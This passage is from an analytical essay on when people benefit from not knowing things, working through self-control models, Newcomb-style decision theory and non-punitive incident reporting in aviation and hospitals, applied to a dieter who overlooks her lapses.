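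The economist John Geanakoplos traced other failures of the theorem to forgetfulness and to taking signals at face value. A dieter who remembers no lapses and trusts that memory too much makes both mistakes.

### Keeping a fact from a later self

The assumption of unchanging utilities fails for anyone whose preferences shift under temptation. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a person who can consume something that may harm her later. She doesn't know how harmful it is, but she can find out without effort or expense. They show that she may stop learning before she knows, and call this strategic ignorance.

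For example, say indulging gives a pleasure of 1 now and causes later harm of 5 times the risk. The tempted self gives anything later half its weight, so she values indulging at 1 − 2.5 × risk and indulges if the risk is below 0.4. The earlier self weighs the pleasure and the harm equally because both are still to come, so she values indulging at 1 − 5 × risk and wants to indulge only if the risk is below 0.2. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7.

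| What the tempted self knows | Value of indulging to her | What she does | Result for the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average risk is 0.5 | −0.25 | Abstains | 0 |
| The risk is 0.3 | 0.25 | Indulges | −0.5 |
| The risk is 0.7 | −0.75 | Abstains | 0 |

Learning the risk therefore leaves the earlier self 0.25 worse off on average, because good news leads the tempted self to indulge when the earlier self still wouldn't want her to, while bad news changes nothing. But if the possible risks were 0.1 and 0.9, which also average 0.5, both selves would want to indulge at 0.1, and the earlier self would gain 0.25 from the information. Not knowing helps her only when it hides a risk between 0.2 and 0.4, where the two selves disagree.

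The tempted self would like to know, because with risks of 0.3 and 0.7 the information is worth 0.125 to her. The earlier self's refusal to look therefore works only if the tempted self can't find out.

This changes if the temptation keeps returning, because today's tempted self then has later selves to restrain. If she looks and finds a risk of 0.3, she gains 0.25 by indulging today but, by her present reckoning, loses 0.25 for each later day on which she indulges. She prefers not to look if she expects more than one further temptation and trusts her later selves not to look either. This requires that there be no known last day. The self on that day would look, so the self before her could not restrain her by staying ignorant and would look too, and so on back to the start. Carrillo and Mariotti found that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for the person's successive selves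 than the one in which she learns everything.

A partial answer can be better still. Starting from the same model, Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) find in *Information Nudges and Self-Control* that such a person does best when she learns only whether her risk is above or below a certain cutoff.

Suppose the risk in the example is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the person learns it exactly, she indulges whenever it is below 0.4. Her earlier self's gains from risks below 0.2 then cancel the losses from risks between 0.2 and 0.4, so full information is worth no more to the earlier self than none. If the person learns only whether the risk is above 0.2, she abstains whenever it is, because risks above 0.2 average 0.6, which is more than 0.4. The earlier self then keeps all the gains, which are worth 0.1, and avoids the losses.

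The warning has to be credible. If no risk exceeded 0.5, risks above 0.2 would average only 0.35, and she would indulge despite the warning. The cutoff would have to rise to 0.3, so people with risks between 0.2 and 0.3 would get no warning and would indulge, though they had hoped not to. Mariotti and colleagues accept this so that the warning works for people at higher risk. They find that full information is best for someone with no bias towards the present.

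### Predictors and blindfolds

Good's assumption that looking has no bearing on how your acts turn out can fail when a predictor is involved. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. If an evidential decision theorist looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor has almost certainly left the opaque box empty. She expects far more money if she declines to look and takes only the opaque box, so she declines. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the transparent version of the problem, she would pay for a blindfold.

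They count this against evidential decision theory. They argue that a rational person should never expect to lose by receiving information, because she can disregard it if she expects it to mislead her. A follower of their functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't need a blindfold, because she acts as she would have committed herself to act, leaving the $1,000 even if she sees the million.

Ahmed and Salow's replacement for Good's theorem helps to explain her advantage. They advise people to make their act depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. The options then include acting the same way whatever the answer is, so people can still do anything they could have done without the information, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. Someone who chooses a whole policy has all these options, but someone who looks, updates and then takes the best act has given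 up the option of ignoring the answer.

However, the argument for FDT is less independent than it seems. An evidential theorist who buys a blindfold is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. She knows how she will choose if she sees the money, so she is right not to look. Anyone who thinks it rational to take both boxes on seeing the million can consider the blindfold a sensible precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their argument is persuasive because FDT reasoners end up richer, and say they would probably endorse blindfolds if those brought more utility.

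Another of Schwarz's cases suggests that FDT reasoners would sometimes prefer not to know something. You have to choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black box.

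Suppose a causal decision theorist thinks it equally likely that the predictor expected her to look or not to look. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which she now values at only $0.50. So she doesn't look. An FDT reasoner doesn't look either, because people who don't look get $2 and people who do get $1. She would pay almost a dollar to have someone draw the curtains. The claim that FDT never gives information a negative value therefore holds only if nobody rewards the reasoner for not looking.

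FDT also gives limited help with temptation. A person who faces the risky indulgence only once, and learns that the risk is 0.3, gains by indulging, judged by her utilities at that moment. If the temptation recurs and she will decide every occasion by the same reasoning, she compares always indulging with always abstaining. If she faces more than one further temptation, she abstains, so her earlier self no longer loses out if she knows the risk.

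### When the probabilities are unknown

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, consider someone who cannot settle on a single probability and works with a set of them. She judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

One of their examples applies to a dieter with an unreliable diary. Suppose she knows, perhaps from her weight, that she lapses two days in three, and wants to guess whether she lapsed on a particular day. That day's page may be blank or filled in, but she doesn't know how this relates to her lapses. Before she opens the diary, her best plan is to guess "lapse" whatever she finds, which will be wrong one time in three.

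Now she opens the diary and finds a blank page. As far as she knows, the probability of a lapse given a blank page could be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever way she guesses, her chance of error could be as high as 1, so she tosses a coin, which limits it to one half. She would do the same if the page were filled in. She can foresee all this and would rather ignore the diary.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that a plan that ignores the diary is at least as good as any other if, for all she knows, the diary is irrelevant to the lapses. More exactly, for every overall rate of lapses she thinks possible, she must also think it possible that lapses occur at that rate independently of the diary.

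They explain the change of mind by imagining a bookie who picks the true probabilities from her set to make her do as badly as possible. If he must pick before anyone sees the page, she should guess "lapse" both before and after she opens the diary. If he can wait until he has seen the page, she should toss the coin and plan from the start to do so. She is inconsistent only if she plans for one bookie and then plays against the other. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) also questions whether such cases involve a real conflict, because a person's plan covers the contingencies she envisages when she makes it.

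The result depends on her preparing for the worst case. If she assigned a single probability to a lapse given a blank page, Good's theorem would apply and she could not expect to lose by looking. Galanis (2021) shows more generally that, for a broad class of preferences over money, more information is always welcome exactly when a person who prefers one plan to another after learning something also preferred it beforehand. The dieter violates this condition because she prefers the coin only after opening the diary. The tempted self's wish to indulge at a risk of 0.3 has the same pattern, although there the utilities change instead of the probabilities.

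### Whose choice, and in which self's interest?

We can tell useful ignorance from harmful ignorance by asking whose choice the information would change and which self the change would serve. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, studies this problem with two people. The first ranks sources of information, knowing that the second will act on the information and may have different preferences or beliefs. An earlier self is in the first person's position, and should welcome a fact if she would approve of what her later, tempted self would do with it.

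By this test, diners who avoid calorie counts are usually harming themselves. In an experiment reported in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 per cent of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in restaurant-style meals, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The information would have led them to eat less, as an earlier self would want.

Impatience alone doesn't explain their refusal. Suppose the risk in the earlier example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. A tempted self who doesn't know which will indulge. If she knew, she would abstain at 0.6, which would be worth 1 to the earlier self and 0.25 even to the tempted self. The model in *Strategic self-ignorance* therefore adds guilt, which people can avoid by not knowing the harm they are doing.

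People can also stay ignorant without wanting to. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) shows that someone with inconsistent preferences may keep putting off learning about her self-control, even when learning is free.

Medical tests are harder to judge. In *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, Kuehn and Wambach model people who have found strategies to counter their own inconsistency, and show that news of a serious illness can make those strategies collapse. The choice between 50 now and 100 later suggests one way this could happen. With five such choices ahead, always waiting was worth more than always taking the 50, but with only three it was worth less. Someone who learns that she has less time left may therefore lose her reason for restraint. But if the test also led to better treatment, the same result would help her in one choice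 and harm her in another.

Noticing a lapse helps the dieter when she plans her meals or sets her penalty, but it may also destroy the confidence she needs at the next temptation. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, observe that people choose strategic ignorance in advance only when it makes them better off in expectation, whereas suppressing bad news they have already received can leave them worse off. Someone who knows that she tends to forget bad news has reason to doubt her good news as well. In their model, suppression can help when tasks are very hard relative to a person's willpower, but it only does harm when they are moderately hard and her bias towards the present is not too strong.

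The dieter learned to look away from her biscuits without deciding in advance that she would be better off not knowing about them. Looking away spares her the penalty that evening, but it also deprives her of the evidence that the penalty is too harsh.

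## Ways to keep a rule without losing sight of lapses

If the dieter found out that her penalty was making her overlook biscuits, she might still want a rule, because she eats too many without one. The rule would have to restrain her without giving her a reason to overlook her lapses. Psychologists and safety regulators have tested parts of several such arrangements, though seldom on people who have to police themselves.

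### Making it safe to notice

The simplest change is to stop punishing the lapses she notices. She could also reward herself for noticing them, for example by having dessert whenever she completes her food diary for the day, even if it includes a biscuit.

This will help only if people look away because they don't want the news. *‘The Ostrich Problem’* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) reviewed evidence that many do. For example, people with diabetes avoid measuring their blood glucose, and few people check their bank balance or keep track of what they eat. Chang, Webb and Benn (2017) asked people why they didn't monitor progress towards their own goals, in *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?* Some of the reasons they endorsed most strongly were that they were doing badly and that the information would oblige them to do something they didn't want to do. Skipping dessert is an obligation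 of that kind. But people can report only motives they know about, and Ainslie thinks people learn to overlook lapses without knowing why.

Hagerman, Onu and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and behavioral responses to daily weight gain during behavioral weight loss*, also observed behaviour, following 50 women for five days in the ninth month of a weight-loss programme. The women answered questions about their feelings after weighing themselves in the morning, and an app showed whether they logged any food that day. On days when a woman had gained weight, even a tenth of a pound, her guilt and shame were on average 0.85 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each extra point went with 36 per cent lower odds of logging food. General bad mood didn't predict logging, which suggests that self-reproach matters more than feeling low. Still, a woman who was already giving up on the programme might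 both feel more ashamed and log less.

Larger studies leave a similar doubt. Frie, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns in Weight and Physical Activity Tracking Data Preceding a Stop*, analysed the records of 1,605 app users who had weighed themselves regularly for at least 16 weeks and then stopped for at least six. They lost an average of 0.47 kg during four weeks of regular weighing, but gained an average of 0.25 kg in the four weeks before they stopped. The weight gain may have discouraged them from weighing themselves, or they may have been losing interest in the diet, which would explain both the gain and the decision to stop weighing. They also took 220 fewer steps a day in those last four weeks, which is consistent with a loss of interest.

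The same users' step counts improved much as the dieter's diary did. After they stopped weighing themselves, they recorded their steps on 6.6 fewer days out of 29, yet their average on the days they did record rose by 110 steps. Frie and colleagues suggest that the users were now recording mainly their more active days.

A LessWrong post, *The Joy of Bias*, argues for welcoming bad news about oneself. Someone who discovers a mistake she has been making for years loses nothing she has already achieved, and correcting it is usually easier than working harder. A commenter replied that this is true if she is certainly wrong, but that someone who doesn't yet know would rather not be proved wrong. The dieter is in that position every evening before she counts her biscuits. A reward for completing the diary avoids the problem because she earns it whatever the count. However, she also decides whether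 the diary is complete, so the reward may tempt her to call it complete without checking.

### What happens to reports when punishment stops

Aviation regulators have a similar problem with pilots and air traffic controllers, who often know about errors that nobody else saw. In Denmark, they reported less when reporting became riskier and more when it became safer. According to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007), freedom of information law required the aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected those who filed reports from punishment. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*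 (2003).

The increase alone doesn't prove that fear had been suppressing reports. Reports would also have risen if immunity had made people careless and caused more incidents. The new law made reporting compulsory too, which could have produced the increase by itself. The earlier fall is better evidence, because pilots and controllers are unlikely to have made half as many mistakes just because the public could read about them.

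Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 the pilots of an airliner had to abandon their take-off from Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found that they bore some blame but did not punish them. Reports from controllers then fell by 50 per cent, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon. The prospect of prosecution and public blame seems to have deterred controllers from reporting, even without punishment.

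Dekker and Laursen say that every reporting system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports, and they infer that organisations learn more as a result. But people can report more errors without making fewer. The best Danish evidence on conduct concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't. Reports helped the authority to trace the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and it began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives these figures for Danish private aviation:

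| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The rise in 2003 may mean only that the campaign made pilots more likely to report. The later fall is what we would expect if the authority had used the reports to make flying safer, but the counts would also fall if private pilots had stopped reporting. There is no sign that reporting declined overall. The authority received about 301 reports of all kinds a month in 2002, and its monthly average up to March 2007 was 308.

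The evidence from hospitals is weaker. In *From blame to learning* (2026), Badran, Khalifa and colleagues trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in "just culture", an approach that avoids blaming people for honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for reckless ones. In questionnaires, 400 staff nurses said they reported errors much more often after the training than before. But the study had no control group, and nurses whose managers had just taken the course may have felt they ought to give such answers.

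In *Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh*, staff reported more events if they thought the hospital responded to errors without punishing people. They also reported more if they received feedback about errors, a link that *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)* also found. So people may need both to feel safe reporting and to see that their reports lead to something useful. These are only correlations, and better evidence is scarce. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review of 44 studies, found none that tracked how often staff actually reported incidents.

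### Promising only to keep a record

The dieter could also promise less. Instead of resolving to eat no biscuits, she could resolve to write down every one she eats. People who use nicotine can likewise commit to tracking how much they use without committing to use less. They can keep this promise even on days when they give in to temptation.

This is especially useful to someone who has a commitment file, a written list of promises to herself, all of which she has kept so far. She believes that a single failure would permanently destroy the file's power, which gives her a strong reason to keep the next promise. The belief makes itself true, because if she broke one promise and then used the file successfully, she would have shown that a failure does no lasting damage, and she would lose that reason to keep later promises.

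Such a file probably won't last if she makes many difficult promises. If she makes one a week and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping each, the file has about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year. If her chance of keeping each is 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 95 per cent. A promise to write something down is usually much easier to keep than a promise to abstain.

Recording can also change what people do. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants in total. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress or to a control group. The programmes greatly increased monitoring and improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person in the programmes did better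 than about 66 per cent of the control group.

The true effect may be smaller. When Harkin and colleagues adjusted for studies that might be missing because their results were disappointing, the figure fell to 0.19, although they think this adjustment probably goes too far. For diet, it was 0.23 before any adjustment. Programmes that added goal-setting or feedback tended to work better, so recording alone may have a smaller effect than the average. It can also backfire. In one experiment they describe, people who used a meter to monitor their sun exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburnt.

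What people record matters too. People who monitored a behaviour improved that behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight. People who monitored an outcome improved it by 0.62 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on the behaviour. If the dieter counts only biscuits, she may eat fewer of them and eat more cheese instead.

In the penalty model, with k at 1, recording every biscuit without punishment would be better than the best penalty if it reduced lapses by more than about 27 per cent. The experimental results aren't in a form we can use to judge whether it would, but they suggest that a private diary is a weak version of the method. The effect on people's goals was 0.19 when they monitored themselves in private, 0.47 when they reported the results to someone and 0.55 when they monitored themselves in public. An audience may also give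 the dieter a reason to hide her lapses, so she should choose one whose reaction she doesn't fear.

The main difficulty is that people stop recording. *Slip Buddy App for Weight Management* cites an online programme in which the share of people who consistently tracked their calories fell from 68 per cent in the first week to 21 per cent by the twelfth. Slip Buddy is designed to reduce the work by having people log only their lapses.

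When someone logs only lapses, every entry is bad news, so a blank page could mean either a good day or a lapse they preferred not to log. In the diary Bénabou and Tirole analysed, the dieter wrote down her successes, which made a blank page informative. Someone who logs only lapses could get some of the same benefit by confirming each evening that they have nothing more to add.

### Records that are hard to forget

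The dieter has to keep deciding to write in a diary. She might do better with records that she creates while doing something else, as shoppers do when they write cheques, which they remember better than card payments. Soman (2001), in *Effects of Payment Mechanism on Spending Behavior*, found that past payments reduced people's intention to buy something else much more when they had written down the amount, and when the money left their account immediately. Losing the money immediately also makes a payment more painful. The dieter needs to remember her lapses better, but extra pain could give her another motive to avoid her records.

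Going through purchases one at a time may bring some of the same benefit without a written record. In the experiments in *Monopoly money* (2008), people were willing to spend more when they could see a credit card logo, but the effect weakened when they estimated their expenses item by item. The dieter could likewise ask herself what she ate at the office, while cooking and in front of the television, instead of asking how the day went. The benefit may not be as large for her, because credit cards may increase spending for reasons that have little to do with memory, such as drawing attention to the benefits of a purchase and away from its price.

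Food wrappers can serve as a record of how much someone has eaten. Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which dieters tasted chocolates and either left the wrappers on the table or put them in a bin already half full of wrappers. Those who left them on the table ate fewer chocolates. They may have found it easier to keep count, or been embarrassed to let the experimenter see a large pile.

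People seem to keep using automatic devices longer than diaries. In *Digital self‐monitoring*, Butryn, Godfrey and colleagues (2019) asked people in a three-month weight-loss programme to log their food, weigh themselves on a wireless scale and wear an activity sensor. Participants logged food and weighed themselves less often over time, but they kept up their monitoring of physical activity. Someone wearing a sensor doesn't have to decide whether to record a lazy afternoon, though she can still leave it off on a day when she expects to be lazy, as some users in Frie and colleagues' study may have done.

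Even a perfect record doesn't help someone who never looks at it. Banks record every payment, yet many people avoid checking their balance. Smart scales record their owners' weight automatically when they step on, but in *Frequency of Self-Weighing and Weight Change*, a study of nearly 10,000 owners, 72.5 per cent took at least one break of 30 days or more from weighing themselves. They gained an average of 0.85 kg during these breaks.

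If the dieter does weigh herself, she can check her food diary against the result. Suppose the diary implies that she should have lost a pound this month, but her weight has stayed the same. A pound of fat stores roughly 3,500 calories, so the diary may be missing 35 biscuits of 100 calories each. This is a rough estimate, because weight fluctuates and she may have misjudged the size of her meals.

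### Planned exceptions and ways back

A rule also has to remain useful when an accurate record shows lapses. *Applying Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) to Understand Overweight and Obesity* reviews studies in which people answered short surveys during their ordinary day. People with overweight or obesity reported an average of 3.47 lapses a week. If one of them promised in her commitment file not to lapse, the file would be useless after about two days. She would also have a strong motive not to see the first biscuit as a lapse, since admitting it would mean losing all the future help she expected from the file.

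According to the same review, lapses raise the risk of further lapses. Hagerman and colleagues cite a study in which people who had regained weight one week lost weight the next only 5 per cent of the time. But the only type of lapse in the review that predicted poorer weight loss was eating at an unintended time. In Hagerman and colleagues' own study, gaining weight reduced motivation among women who were dissatisfied with their overall progress, but not among those who were satisfied. Perhaps a setback discourages people less when they can see it as part of a longer and more successful effort.

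Allowing people to resume a commitment after breaking it limits the harm a lapse can do. Users of Beeminder, an online service, stake money on their goals and can pay to resume if they fail. They can lie about their progress, but this is probably harder than quietly breaking a promise to themselves. If they found that they could lie without consequences, the service would no longer keep them to their goals.

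Suppose the dieter expects 100 units of future benefit from a commitment. If one failure ends it, she loses all 100 by admitting a lapse. If she can restore it by giving up 10 units, she has much less reason to hide the lapse. But she will now give in to a temptation worth 20 units, because she still gains 10 after restoring the commitment.

Setting exceptions in advance avoids some failures. The dieter might allow herself cake on her family's birthdays and list the dates in January. She can easily check a date against the list, whereas a flexible rule fails when she can invent excuses afterwards.

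People with good self-control seem to make exceptions. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysed 32,049 reports from 559 people about their everyday desires. Those who scored higher on self-control had desires that conflicted less with their goals, and they tended to indulge when the conflict was weak. Both tendencies were associated with greater well-being. But Wenzel and colleagues leave open whether people choose these occasions deliberately, so their results don't show that listing exceptions in advance helps.

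The dieter may also revise the list, deciding after a bad week that colleagues' birthdays count as well. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 studies, found that people lower their goals after failure and raise them after success. Lowering an unrealistic goal can be sensible, but just after a lapse is a poor time to decide. The dieter could allow herself to change the list only on fixed dates. That would also help prevent the opposite mistake, which she made when misleadingly good records led her to raise her penalty.

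### Investments instead of threats

The threat of a penalty may keep someone to a plan that no longer makes sense. A person who resolves in January to exercise twice a week doesn't know how busy she will be in March. If she feels reluctant then, she may be lazy or may have noticed a good reason to change the plan. If she faces a penalty, she is more likely to suppress the reluctance than to ask what caused it.

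She could instead look for something that is worth doing now only if she will follow through later. Suppose equipment for a home gym costs $600. If she trains twice a week for a year, it saves her $1,000 in fees and travel, and if she doesn't, it is worth nothing to her. If p is the probability that she will train, then

expected gain from buying = p × 1,000 − 600,

so she should buy it only if p is above 60 per cent.

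Before buying the equipment, she should ask whether she expects to train if she has it, and whether she would then be happier overall than if she had done nothing. If both answers are yes, the purchase is probably sensible, though the chance that she won't train counts against it. By contrast, someone who stakes $600 on her own training wants the possible loss to frighten her. If she trains, she only gets her money back, so the stake is useful only if the threat changes what she does.

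This arrangement depends much less on noticing lapses, because nobody has to detect or penalize a missed session and she gains nothing by forgetting one. But she needs accurate information earlier, when she estimates p. Someone who overestimates how often she has exercised, as people did in the gym study by Sial and colleagues, will probably buy too much equipment. Annual gym memberships carry the same risk, and may also make people feel satisfied that they have done something about their fitness before they have exercised at all.

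A UDT 1.1 reasoner would compare "buy and train" with her other policies and, if it was best, carry it out. A person can't assume that she will train after she buys. The purchase may make her more likely to train, by making it convenient or by changing how she sees herself, and she can include this in her estimate of p. But she shouldn't rely on the money she has spent to keep her going. Gourville and Soman (1998), in *Payment depreciation*, found that people are most interested in using a purchase around the time they pay for it, so several small purchases may sustain her better than one large one. If she trains only because she feels guilty about wasting the money, however, her investment has become another threat.

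It is harder to invest in not eating biscuits. The dieter could spend Sunday cooking a week's lunches, which is worth the trouble only if she eats them. On Friday she could count the boxes left in the freezer to see how often she had eaten something else for lunch, but she couldn't tell from them whether she had also eaten biscuits.

### Can reports be safe if the conduct has a cost?

The strongest objection to leniency is that it removes deterrence. If the dieter can write down six biscuits and still have dessert, the rule gives her no reason to stop at five. Having to record the biscuits may restrain her somewhat, but a strong temptation could easily outweigh that.

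She can keep some deterrence if something other than her own report might reveal a lapse. Let r be the penalty for a lapse she records and u the penalty for one that she leaves out but that comes to light anyway. Let q be the probability that this happens. She does better to record a lapse as long as

r < q × u.

If q is 0.3 and u is 10, hiding a lapse carries an expected penalty of 3, so she will record her lapses honestly as long as r is below 3. With r just below 3, she also resists every temptation worth less than r. If she raises r to 5, she will leave her lapses out, because the expected penalty for hiding one is still only 3. She therefore gains almost no deterrence and loses her records. If nothing else can reveal a lapse, q is zero, and any penalty for recorded lapses gives her a reason to leave them out.

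Danish aviation law follows this pattern, with r at zero for most errors. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people get immunity only if they report an incident within 72 hours, and they can be fined for failing to report one. Controllers know that a pilot may report the same incident, so staying silent may not protect them. A controller who also reports it keeps the immunity.

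Setting r at zero for everything would leave deliberate misconduct undeterred, so the law excludes sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse from immunity. It also excludes accidents. Immunity for ordinary errors weakens deterrence only a little, because people don't choose to make them and pilots already have good reason to avoid a collision. Employers may still retrain controllers or withdraw their certification for safety, but not as punishment. This distinction may not do much to reassure someone who fears losing their job.

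The United States separates finding a violation from punishing it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), people report to NASA, which acts as a third party between them and the regulator. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will waive the sanction if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it in time. It doesn't waive sanctions for criminal offences or accidents. The Dutch controllers' reaction suggests that some people would fear the finding alone. The dieter might too, since admitting a lapse can damage her confidence even if she keeps her dessert.

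All these schemes must separate honest errors from conduct that deserves punishment. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, protects acts that are "commensurate with" a person's experience or training, but not gross negligence or wilful violations, as FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol* reports. Hospitals often add a middle category, "at-risk" behaviour. According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, managers should redesign the system after human error, coach staff after at-risk behaviour, and, if necessary, discipline them for reckless behaviour.

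The middle category, at-risk behaviour, is hard to apply. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, people's judgements of filmed examples of unsafe care varied around this category. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* adds that professional groups may disagree about what is acceptable, and that knowing how badly an incident turned out distorts people's judgement of it. If staff can't predict how a manager will classify their conduct, a promise of immunity for honest errors will do less to encourage reporting.

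The dieter can't just copy the aviation rules. She may eat a biscuit absent-mindedly, but she usually knows what she is doing, so immunity for honest errors wouldn't cover most of her lapses. If she extended the immunity to deliberate lapses, she would lose the deterrence she wanted. She needs a modest penalty for recorded lapses and a check that she doesn't control.

For example, she could eat a lighter supper after each biscuit she records, and ask a friend to compare her diary with her weight once a week. A lighter supper is a small penalty that also helps offset the biscuit. She would face a harsher penalty from the friend only if her weight didn't fit her diary or if she missed the weekly meeting, since people often stop weighing themselves after they have gained weight.

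The check will sometimes be wrong. If her weight casts doubt on an honest diary with probability f, she risks the larger penalty even when she records everything, and the condition becomes

r < (q − f) × u.

If q is 0.3, f is 0.1 and u is 10, the most she can charge herself for a recorded biscuit falls from 3 to 2. If the scales cast doubt on honest diaries as often as dishonest ones, any charge gives her a reason to leave biscuits out of the diary.
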